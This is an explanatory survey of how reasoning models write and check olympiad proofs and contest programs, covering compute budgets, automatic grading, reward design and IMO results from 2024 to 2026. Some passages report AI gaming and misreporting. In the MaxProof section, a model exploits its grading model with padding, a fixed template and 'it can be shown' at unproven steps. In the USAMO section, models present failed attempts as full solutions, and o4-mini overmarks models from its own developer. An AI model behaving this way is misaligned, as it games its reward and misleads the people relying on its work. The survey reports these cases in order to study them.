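The training greatly improved the model's score at a limit of 8,000 tokens but lowered it by 22 points at 64,000. Before training, the model scored low at small limits mostly because it ran out of tokens, hitting the 8,000-token limit on 95% of its attempts.

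Zavidnyi and colleagues took a version of the model trained with a 4,000-token cap, removed the end of its reasoning and its answer, and added "Wait", up to four times per problem. The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens on average, but its AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token limit did not change, so the problem was not merely that it stopped too early.

This appears to happen because unfinished attempts receive no reward, so training discourages long reasoning along with bad reasoning. Training on easy arithmetic problems, which rarely need that many tokens, reduced performance less at 64,000 tokens but also improved it less at 8,000. Fine-tuning on truncated traces produced the same plateau, while fine-tuning on naturally short ones did not.

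Shorter traces sometimes lowered scores only slightly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the version trained with an 8,000-token cap scored only one point below the starting model at the highest token limit while writing about a fifth as many tokens. The experiments show that a plateau can come from a model's training and not from the problems. They used models of roughly 4 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show whether the largest reasoning models have similar plateaus.

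### Finding a strategy and finishing the proof

A fixed number of tokens can go to one long attempt or several short ones. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with attempts that the model writes one after another while seeing its earlier answers. Independent attempts did better on mathematics and programming, and the main reason seemed to be that a model explores less once it has seen its own answers. But Hasan and colleagues found that on olympiad proofs the better choice depends on two separate abilities, discovering a strategy that works and executing it as a complete proof.

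They divide an attempt into equal blocks of compute. Let p(k) be the probability that the attempt first finds a workable strategy in block k. Let ε(ℓ) be the probability that it completes the proof within ℓ blocks of finding the strategy, counting the block in which it found it. A strategy found in block k of a K-block attempt leaves K − k + 1 blocks, so the probability of a complete proof within K blocks is

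s(K) = Σ p(k) ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K.

If each block has the same chance α of producing a strategy when no earlier block has, then p(k) = α(1 − α)^(k−1). For N independent attempts, the pass@k formula gives the probability that at least one succeeds as 1 − (1 − s(K))^N.

Suppose that α is 0.2. Suppose also that an attempt finishes the proof in the same block where it finds a strategy with probability 0.5, and always finishes if it has at least one more block. An eight-block attempt finds a strategy in its first seven blocks, and so finishes the proof, with probability 1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.790. Finding one only in the last block adds 0.8⁷ × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.021, for a total success probability of about 81%. A one-block attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the probability that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

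The last two columns below change only the assumption about finishing.

| Division of eight blocks | Half finish at once, the rest need one more block (%) | All finish at once (%) | Half finish at once, the rest never (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt of 8 blocks | 81 | 83 | 42 |
| 2 attempts of 4 blocks | 79 | 83 | 50 |
| 4 attempts of 2 blocks | 73 | 83 | 55 |
| 8 attempts of 1 block | 57 | 83 | 57 |

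When execution is immediate, ε is 1 from the start and s(K) becomes 1 − (1 − α)^K. The probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − α)^(NK), which depends only on the total number of blocks, NK. One attempt of eight blocks is as likely to succeed as eight attempts of one block, because each block has the same chance α of finding the strategy, whichever attempt it belongs to.

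If more time helps to finish a proof, long attempts help most when strategies are hard to find. When α is reduced to 0.01 in the first column, one long attempt succeeds 7.3% of the time, compared with 3.9% for eight short ones. In the last column, the model can get stuck on a strategy it will never manage to carry out, so starting again is better.

#### The test on 57 olympiad problems

Hasan and colleagues tested the model on 35 problems from 2026 olympiads and team selection tests, plus 22 from an existing benchmark. They left out geometry because models turn it into algebra too long for people to check. The total budget was eight blocks of 200,000 output tokens each, or 1.6 million tokens. During an attempt, the model repeatedly criticised and revised its own proof. Another AI model graded the proofs, and a panel of IMO medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of the 50 proofs they checked.

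To measure execution on its own, the researchers gave the solver a correct strategy in at most 25 words and ran it three times per problem, for eight blocks each time. To estimate α, they ran 24 unaided one-block attempts per problem and divided the success rate by ε(1). They then predicted the results of longer unaided attempts without using any data from those attempts.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
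|---|---|---|
| Unaided success in one block | 80.6% | 51.6% |
| Solved within one block, given the strategy | 162 of 171 | 113 of 171 |
| Solved within eight blocks, given the strategy | 168 of 171 | 153 of 171 |

Once GPT-5.5 has a strategy, it nearly always finishes within a block, so it is close to the middle column of the worked case. A formula that treats every block as a fresh chance predicted how many of GPT-5.5's 171 eight-block attempts would succeed, with a typical error of 2.4. Adding execution to the formula didn't improve the forecast. Opus 4.8 often needs more time to write out a proof after finding the main idea. For Opus, adding execution reduced the typical error from 7.2 to 2.9, and from 9.2 to 3.0 for pairs of four-block attempts.

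The 25-word sketches helped because of their content. On the 35 new problems, Opus succeeded in 45 of 105 one-block attempts without a sketch, 41 with a sketch meant for a different problem and 73 with the sketch for the problem at hand.

The assumptions don't suit every model. The researchers tested whether the timing of a strategy matters by adding the sketch to attempts that had failed after three blocks. The GPT models and Opus did about as well as when they had the sketch from the start. Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, solved only 17 of 71, compared with 34 when it had the sketch early. Muse also seemed to find fewer new strategies late in an attempt, which resembles the loss of exploration that Gu and colleagues described. For four attempts of two blocks each, the formula predicted 78.5 successes in 171 trials, and Muse had 93. Most of that error arose because Muse did better in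 the first block of these attempts than in the one-block attempts used for the estimate.

The same reasoning can help decide whether to continue an unfinished attempt or start again. In the worked case, after one block without a proof, continuing for another block succeeds 20% of the time, while a fresh one-block attempt succeeds 10% of the time. In the experiment, always starting again worked better for Muse and GPT-5.5, and always continuing worked better for Opus and GPT-5.4. A rule based on the formula lost slightly fewer solutions on average than the better of these two policies for each model, but for Muse it did worse than always starting again. Muse often stopped by itself after accepting a wrong proof, which happened in 38 of its 171 unaided eight-block attempts, compared with four for Opus and none for GPT-5.5.

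The experiment counted a problem as solved if any attempt had a valid proof at the end of any block, even if the model later broke the proof. This criterion doesn't account for the losses that Caldarella and colleagues measured or the difficulty of picking the right attempt. A reliable verifier matters more for several short attempts than for a single long one, so the formula makes short attempts look better than they are in practice.

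### What more effort costs

Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens, according to the news site The Decoder, so an eight-block attempt could cost $40 in output alone. Users of commercial models normally choose a reasoning effort, such as low, high or max, rather than a number of tokens. This setting controls how much the model thinks.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort settings on the company's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests that includes long practical tasks as well as questions. At low effort the model scored 58 and wrote 13.1 million tokens over the whole index, which cost about $650 for output alone at $50 per million tokens. At max effort it scored 66 and wrote 143.7 million tokens, which cost about $7,000. The last step up, from the second-highest setting to max, was the least rewarding, raising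 the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

Higher effort also adds waiting time. Artificial Analysis reports that on a later version of the index, whose costs are not comparable with the earlier version's, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 19.2 minutes and cost $6.24 per task at max effort. The Decoder reports that on a separate set of long office tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost $10.41 per task at high effort and $17.79 at max.

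A better model can be cheaper to use even at a higher setting. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 at its high setting could outperform Opus 4.8 at a lower cost per task. Repeated attempts multiply the cost. At Fable 5.1's $3.76 per task, a vote among 64 attempts would cost about $240. Generating 1,000 attempts, the number OpenAI re-ranked for o1, would cost $3,760, plus the cost of scoring them.

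## Writing and checking olympiad proofs

A model can reach the right answer to a contest problem without being able to prove it. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the March 2025 USAMO and had people grade the proofs. By then the leading models scored about as well as top students on the AIME, but on the USAMO the best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2.0 or less.

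### Right answers, poor proofs

Problem 5 of that contest asks for which k the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0), ..., C(n, n) is divisible by n + 1 for every n. For n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2^k + 1, which is a multiple of 3 only when k is even, so k must be even. A few more small cases suggest that every even k works. This guess is correct and would earn full marks in a contest that grades only final answers. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

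Each model tried each problem four times. All four graders had been on a national IMO team or in the last stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each solution independently. The USAMO publishes no marking schemes, so the graders wrote their own. For Problem 1, which is about the digits of n^k in base 2n, they gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound and one for finishing. A solution lost the last point if it did not prove how many digits the number can have.

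The best four models were a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. Of the four, only Gemini was available before the problems became public, so the other three may have seen solutions in training. The other seven models wrote 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3 on Problem 1, got full marks.

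The graders recorded the first error in each failed solution, and faulty logic was the most common. On Problem 2, for example, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one index and then asserted it for all indices. Other solutions rested on unproven assumptions or followed a strategy that could not work. In Problem 3, a game in which Alice has a winning strategy, most models argued from the start that her opponent wins. Calculation errors were rarer, except in the original R1's solutions. o3-mini often called a step "trivial" when the proof depended on it, and Gemini cited theorems that the graders could not find.

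Some of the errors look like habits from training on final answers. On Problem 5, Alibaba's QwQ found that all even k satisfy the condition but then put the single number 2 in a box as its answer. Models also checked small cases and declared that the pattern continued, which earns the reward when a program checks only the answer. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as full solutions. The only exceptions Petrov and colleagues mention are two attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

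### Can a model mark a proof?

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so Petrov and colleagues tested whether models could replace the graders. They gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked solution. The table shows the average total out of 42 that each grader awarded.

| Model that wrote the proofs | People | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
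| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
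| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times the mark that people gave them, and it ranked QwQ first. o4-mini came much closer to the human marks for most other companies' models. But it gave o1-pro and o3-mini, which OpenAI also made, roughly ten times what they deserved.

Later models mark better, though still not as well as people. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planted errors in them, such as a lemma applied without justification. This gave them 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs, which two experts marked from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa,

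κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / 49.

O_ij is how often one grader gives mark i and the other gives j, and E_ij is how often that would happen if the two sets of marks were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the weights are the squared differences between marks, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

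The two experts reached 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. No model reached 0.70, a common minimum for automatic marking in education, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without either, the best model reached 0.53. Taking the most common of 16 marks was only about 5% better than using a single mark, presumably because a model tends to misjudge the same proof in the same way each time.

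Much published work on olympiad proofs relies on IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks from Google that includes ProofBench and a test of automatic graders called GradingBench. Ospanov and colleagues gave the IMO-Bench grader's instructions to four models. Agreement with the experts was 0.52 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and between 0.19 and 0.42 for the other three. Averaging over many proofs partly cancels random errors but not a consistent bias. On average, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.9 points too many per proof, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 1.2 too few.

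Ospanov and colleagues improved how some models mark proofs. The model writes a justification for each of the eight possible marks, then repeatedly rates how fair the justifications are, rating the more promising ones more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66.

These figures are much worse than those of Hasan and colleagues, whose panel of IMO medallists agreed with an AI grader on 48 of 50 proofs. Hasan and colleagues only needed to know whether a proof was valid, while Ospanov and colleagues asked how many points a deliberately damaged proof deserved. Experts also disagree about partial credit, so an automatic verdict that a proof is complete is probably more trustworthy than an automatic score of 4 out of 7.

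### When the grader supplies the reward

Reinforcement learning requires a mark for every attempt, and R1-Zero's training involved 5.3 million attempts. People can't mark that many proofs, and no program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so developers who want to reward the proof itself have to use a grading model. DeepSeek avoided grading models with R1-Zero because models learn to exploit them during training.

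*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened when MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, trained its M2 generation of models on the marks of a single grading model. Training looked healthy for several hundred rounds, but by then the proofs had grown from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, which made gaps harder to spot. More than 80% followed one template of numbered steps and a "Verification" section, whether or not it suited the problem. The model would write "it can be shown" at the hardest point of an argument and move on, and the grader rarely caught the gap because everything around it was correct. The model had also learned to use phrasings that this grader marked higher.

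For the next generation, M3, MiniMax put four safeguards between the proof and the reward:

1. Fixed rules give zero to empty, repetitive or overlong proofs.
2. Another model strips out stock openings, step headings and "verification" sections, so that formatting earns nothing.
3. Three judges mark what remains. Two use a marking scheme, and the third simply looks for errors.
4. The reward is the lowest of the three marks.

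Requiring all three judges to accept a proof rejects some sound proofs but keeps out many more flawed ones. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of sound proofs and 10% of flawed ones, independently of the others. In a group of one sound and fifteen flawed proofs, a single judge would accept on average 0.9 sound proofs and 1.5 flawed ones, so most of the rewards would go to flawed proofs. If all three must accept, the averages fall to 0.73 and 0.015. Real judges make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. The rule is still worthwhile because rejecting a sound proof wastes one attempt, while accepting a flawed one trains the model to write more like it.

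MiniMax's update rule resembles GRPO, but with marks from 0 to 7 instead of right or wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's marks can exaggerate small differences. If seven proofs get 6 and one gets 7, the last has a normalized score of +2.65, the same as a single correct attempt among seven failures, although the difference may be noise in the marking. The training therefore skips any group whose marks hardly vary.

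The same run produced the training data for a verifier. The verifier has to write an analysis of a proof, list the specific errors and then choose one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong". MiniMax didn't train it to predict a mark, because a model can do that from the look of a proof without finding any errors. Matching the known errors earns 70% of the reward and the verdict earns 30%, with half credit for a verdict one step off. A third round of training taught the model to repair a flawed proof given a list of its errors, using only repairs that the strict grader found flawless. MiniMax then merged the three abilities into one model, so M3 can write, criticise or repair proofs depending on the prompt.

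### What each stage of training added to SU-01

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of what proof rewards contribute, because it reports test results for SU-01 after every training stage. SU-01 is the 30-billion-parameter model that served as the teacher in SimpleOPD. Its training started from a reasoning model that scored about 90% on the 2025 and 2026 AIME but only 20% on ProofBench. AnswerBench, also part of IMO-Bench, checks only final answers.

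| Stage | AnswerBench (%) | ProofBench, basic (%) | ProofBench, advanced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning on written proofs, checks and repairs | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on whole proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
| Checking and revising at test time | | 91.0 | 49.5 |

The fine-tuning used 338,000 examples, mostly from a DeepSeek model that had been trained with proof rewards. Fine-tuning made the model worse at finding answers but much better at writing proofs. The next stage rewarded only correct final answers, on 8,967 problems, but it also raised proof scores by 19 points on the basic problems and 10 on the advanced ones. So rewarding answers improves proofs, at least in a model that has already learned to write them. Rewarding whole proofs then added 13 points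 on the advanced problems and almost nothing elsewhere.

The reward in that last stage came from DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model that DeepSeek built to write and judge proofs, and the first open model to reach gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. It read each complete solution and scored it 1 or 0. The researchers added two methods for problems that the model being trained usually failed. They turned failed proofs into new exercises in which the model had to find and fix the mistakes. When only one attempt in a group succeeded, they stored it and trained on it again until at least four attempts in a new group solved the problem. This second method addresses the danger Zhou described, that a rare solution disappears before training has rewarded it often enough.

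### Writing, criticising and revising

The final row of the table comes from extra computation, which SU-01 spends in a loop that Huang and Yang published in 2025:

1. The model writes a proof, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It rereads the proof and repairs weak steps.
3. Under a different prompt, it checks the result and writes a report of errors and unjustified claims.
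4. It reads the report and accepts the proof, rejects it or sends it back to step 2.

The loop ends when the proof passes the check repeatedly or the allowance runs out. Huang and Yang used it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 IMO. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests and has experts mark their proofs, had tried Gemini, Grok 4 and other public models on the same problems. None scored more than 13 points, according to Tomorrow's World Today, even though each model wrote 32 solutions and picked one by judging them in pairs. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) recounts that Gemini reached gold-medal level with the loop and no further training.

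A second pass likely helps in part because a single attempt can run out of tokens. On the 2026 USAMO, SU-01's first drafts had a median length of 106,000 tokens, its revisions 83,000 and its checks 28,700. A model that uses most of its token limit finding the main idea can start a second pass from that idea and complete the argument.

Without the loop, SU-01 scored 21 on the 2025 IMO problems and 15 on the 2026 USAMO, both worth a bronze medal. With the loop it scored 35 on each, missing one problem in each. Human experts marked the proofs from the loop, whereas an automatic grader marked the others, so the exact gains are uncertain. Among the 340 students who took the 2026 USAMO, the top score was also 35 and the median was 6.

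MiniMax built a larger search around M3. The model writes 32 proofs and checks each one four times, keeping the lowest mark. In each of up to ten rounds, it takes four of the best proofs, avoiding near-duplicates, and revises each in two ways, once to repair the listed errors and once to look for a different route to the proof. The search can produce up to 112 proofs and 448 checks for a single problem. It stops early only when two proofs have full marks, because a single perfect mark could be a grading mistake. The top four proofs then enter a tournament, in which the model votes three times on each pair.

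*Generate, Critique, Repair*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that M3 scored 27 on the 2025 IMO and 26 on the 2026 USAMO with one attempt per problem, and 35 and 36 with the search. On Problem 2 of the USAMO, the tournament did not pick the best proof the search had found.

All of these loops rely on a model finding errors in its own work, but it may miss the same gap when checking a proof as when writing it. SU-01's remaining failures fit this pattern. On Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, it wrongly assumed that reordering the columns of a grid would not change the problem, and repeated checking did not lead it to a correct proof.

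### Proofs that a program can check

A formal language removes the need to trust a grader. In Lean, both the statement and the proof are code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n² looks like this:

```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
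  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem, and the rest proves it by induction. The `zero` line handles the empty sum. The `succ` line assumes the result for n (named `ih`) and proves it for n + 1. It splits off the last term, 2n + 1, and replaces the other terms by n². That leaves n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², which the command `ring` proves by algebra. Lean would reject the file if the model wrote "it can be shown" in place of these steps.

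Formal proof is attractive as a training reward because a model can't earn the reward with length or confident phrasing. But as Petrov and colleagues point out, a small error invalidates a formal proof that is otherwise right, whereas an olympiad grader might take off a point. Formal proofs also need every routine step spelled out, and models have been trained less on writing them than on writing ordinary mathematics.

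The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Someone still has to compare the two statements, but they can do that in a few minutes, without having to check pages of argument.

Systems that write formal proofs have kept pace with those that write ordinary ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs at the 2024 IMO. In 2025 a system from the company Harmonic formally proved the same five problems that Google's and OpenAI's language models solved in natural language. In 2026 AxiomProver, a Lean system from the startup Axiom Math, was among the systems that solved all six problems.

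### The IMO results, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind used two systems together on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combined a language model with the kind of search that DeepMind had developed for board games. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a neural network, which suggests constructions, with a program that makes deductions from them. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions. The systems needed two to three days, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, while students get nine hours.

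Google and OpenAI tested language models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The models read the problems and wrote proofs in English. Both models solved the first five problems, failed the sixth and scored 35 of 42 points, the cut-off for a gold medal. Google took part at the IMO's invitation, and the IMO's graders marked its proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the proofs clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI ran its own test and had three former IMO medallists mark the results. Marcus notes in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that 45 of the 72 students who won gold also scored 35. Five students scored 42.

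AI systems first achieved perfect scores at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Shanghai. Two systems from Chinese companies, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from the social-media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), scored 42, as did seven of the 666 students. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit proofs to the IMO's organisers by a deadline, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). RedNote said the rules allowed no human help during the test. Its model was the smallest in a family of three, and the company planned to release it openly, as Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

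Other developers and users ran the same problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the most detailed of these tests. The model was told to write a rigorous proof within 256,000 output tokens, without tools or a program that called it repeatedly. Anthropic collected four independent solutions to each problem. When an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic retried at a lower effort setting, which was necessary for one of the 24 solutions.

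To mark the proofs, Anthropic had a model write a marking scheme for each problem and checked the schemes against published solutions. Three models then judged every proof separately. A proof counted only if all three accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts marked one proof for each problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, and o4-mini had marked other OpenAI models generously, so bias was a concern. The experts' marks largely remove that concern, because Anthropic chose which proofs they would see before knowing the verdicts. The 24 acceptances are limited evidence of consistency. If every proof had an 88% chance of being correct, a run of 24 would still occur about 5% of the time, but all six proofs would be correct in only 46% of attempts. The true rate is probably higher than 88%, but a test of this size can't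 rule that figure out.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. Cline, which makes a coding tool, ran eight models on the problems and had the proofs marked blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cut-off, for 12 cents, about 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost to run.

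| Year | System | Score | Graders | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians | Problems translated by people, up to three days |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO graders | Official entry |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists | OpenAI's own test |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO | Problems released after the students' exam |
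| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO | Problems released after the students' exam |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Three models, with experts marking one proof per problem | Anthropic's own test, no tools |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Blind marking for Cline | Cline's own test |

The contest was new in each case, which protects against memorised solutions. Opus 5's training data, for example, ended in May 2026, two months before the contest.

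### How much did the 2025 medals reveal?

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, argued in August 2025 that the gold medals had added little to what was known about the models' abilities. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where about 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. The five problems that the models solved were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. The sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. Models had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. No problem on the 2025 paper was rated between 25 and 50, so the contest could not show where in that range the models' ability ended.

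Epoch AI also read the proofs and found few surprises. The models solved Problem 3 with the obvious approach, substituting prime numbers into the given condition. Problem 1 asks how many of n lines that cover a triangular grid of points can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. A person can see that for n of at least 4, one line must run along a side, and removing it leaves a smaller copy of the same problem. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The natural guess is 4,048, but the answer is 2,112, which no language model found.

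In Epoch AI's view, the medals did show reliability. Each company could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. This was a large change from March, when models' proofs were confidently worded but full of gaps.

The 2026 contest was a better test because it had more than one hard problem. The gold cut-off fell from 35 to 29. The UK team tied for eighth among 117 countries. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), all six UK students solved Problems 1 and 4, five completely solved Problem 5, and only two solved Problem 2. One student, who finished with a perfect score, solved Problems 3 and 6, and none of the others got more than one point on either. Six students are a small sample, and their marks are no substitute for Chen's ratings, but they suggest that Problems 3 and 6 were hard even for a strong team. Several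 AI systems solved both problems.

Epoch AI was right that the 2025 result didn't locate the models' limit. The limit was further away, or moved faster, than a cautious reading of the medals suggested. A year after the best systems failed to find even the answer to Problem 6, a small RedNote model and a general-purpose model working without tools produced complete papers.

It is harder to judge from marks whether the models had also gained the creativity that Epoch AI was looking for, because any valid proof earns seven points, however long or unilluminating. On the geometry problem of the 2025 USAMO, 9 of the 44 solutions were correct, and all nine used heavy algebra with no geometric idea. SU-01 solved a geometry problem on the 2026 USAMO by rewriting the whole figure in complex numbers, where most contestants would chase angles. Li and colleagues call that proof ingenious. They also found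 that the model did best when it could turn a problem into a rigid formal calculation, and worse when the solution depended on a subtle combinatorial structure or on a strategy that had to hold throughout a long process.

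## Solving programming contest problems

A contest program, like a proof, has to cover every case, but a computer can judge it in seconds.

### One small problem

A contest problem specifies a maximum input size, because that determines which algorithms are fast enough. In one easy problem, the program has one second to find the largest total of any unbroken run of one or more numbers in a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers, some of them negative. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the answer is 5, from the run 4, −1, 2.

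The obvious program adds up every run of consecutive numbers in the list and keeps the largest total. A list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion runs, and a fast program does roughly a billion simple steps per second, so this takes at least 20 seconds. A contestant should make this estimate before writing any code.

A faster program needs an idea. The best run ending at a given number is either that number alone or that number added to the best run ending just before it. One pass through the list is therefore enough:

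```
def best_run(a):
    here = best = a[0]
    for x in a[1:]:
        here = max(x, here + x)
        best = max(best, here)
    return best
```

On the example, `here` takes the values 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5, and the largest is 5.

An easy mistake is to start both totals at 0. The program still returns 5 on the example, but it returns 0 instead of −3 for a list containing only −3. In C++, if the numbers can be as large as a billion, a total can reach 200 trillion, which doesn't fit in a standard 32-bit integer. Good hidden tests include such edge cases.

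The slow program might still earn the points for IOI subtasks with short lists. It is also simple enough to trust, so a contestant can use it to check the fast one.

### A million attempts per problem

DeepMind's AlphaCode, published in 2022, made up for a low success rate by generating a huge number of programs. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted ten. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces.

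If a model writes a correct program once in 100,000 attempts, a million attempts will contain about ten correct ones. The difficulty is finding one with only ten submissions. AlphaCode filtered out programs that looked faulty and grouped the rest by how they behaved when run. If a problem has only one right answer for each input, all correct programs give the same outputs, while faulty ones tend to go wrong in different ways, so programs in a large group are more likely to be correct. This is similar to taking a majority vote over the programs' outputs on many inputs.

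### Choosing 50 programs out of 10,000

OpenAI used a similar method with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that it trained further on programming problems. The ratings below come from simulated Codeforces contests.

| System | Rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1,258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96 |
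| o1-ioi with its full selection method | 2,214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8 |

Selection raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, three times as much as the extra training had. At the 2024 IOI, the system chose its submissions as follows:

1. It split each task into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs. (OpenAI gives this number per subtask in one passage and per problem in another.)
2. The model wrote generators of random test inputs, and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. The system kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted.
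3. The system ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped programs whose outputs all matched.
4. It scored each program using a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the public tests. A group's score was its members' average, minus a penalty for each submission already made from that group.
5. It submitted the top program from the top group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest. After solving a subtask, it rejected programs for larger subtasks whose outputs disagreed with the solution it had found.

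The penalty in step 4 makes sense because programs that behave similarly will probably fail in similar ways. OpenAI tuned the weights on tasks from earlier IOIs.

The system competed live under the same limits as the students, through a portal hosted by a member of the IOI's technical committee. It scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. So the model could write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system could not reliably select them.

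### How o3 checked its own programs

OpenAI dropped most of this procedure for o3. It generated 1,024 attempts at each 2024 IOI task from the original problem statement and submitted the 50 that used the most compute. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, but o3's training data ended before it.

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 had learned to do some of the testing itself while it was thinking. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a simple, slow program alongside its fast one and compared their outputs. In OpenAI's example, o3 ran both programs on random strings of a's and b's up to four letters long. The same kind of test would catch the faulty program above once it included a list of one negative number.

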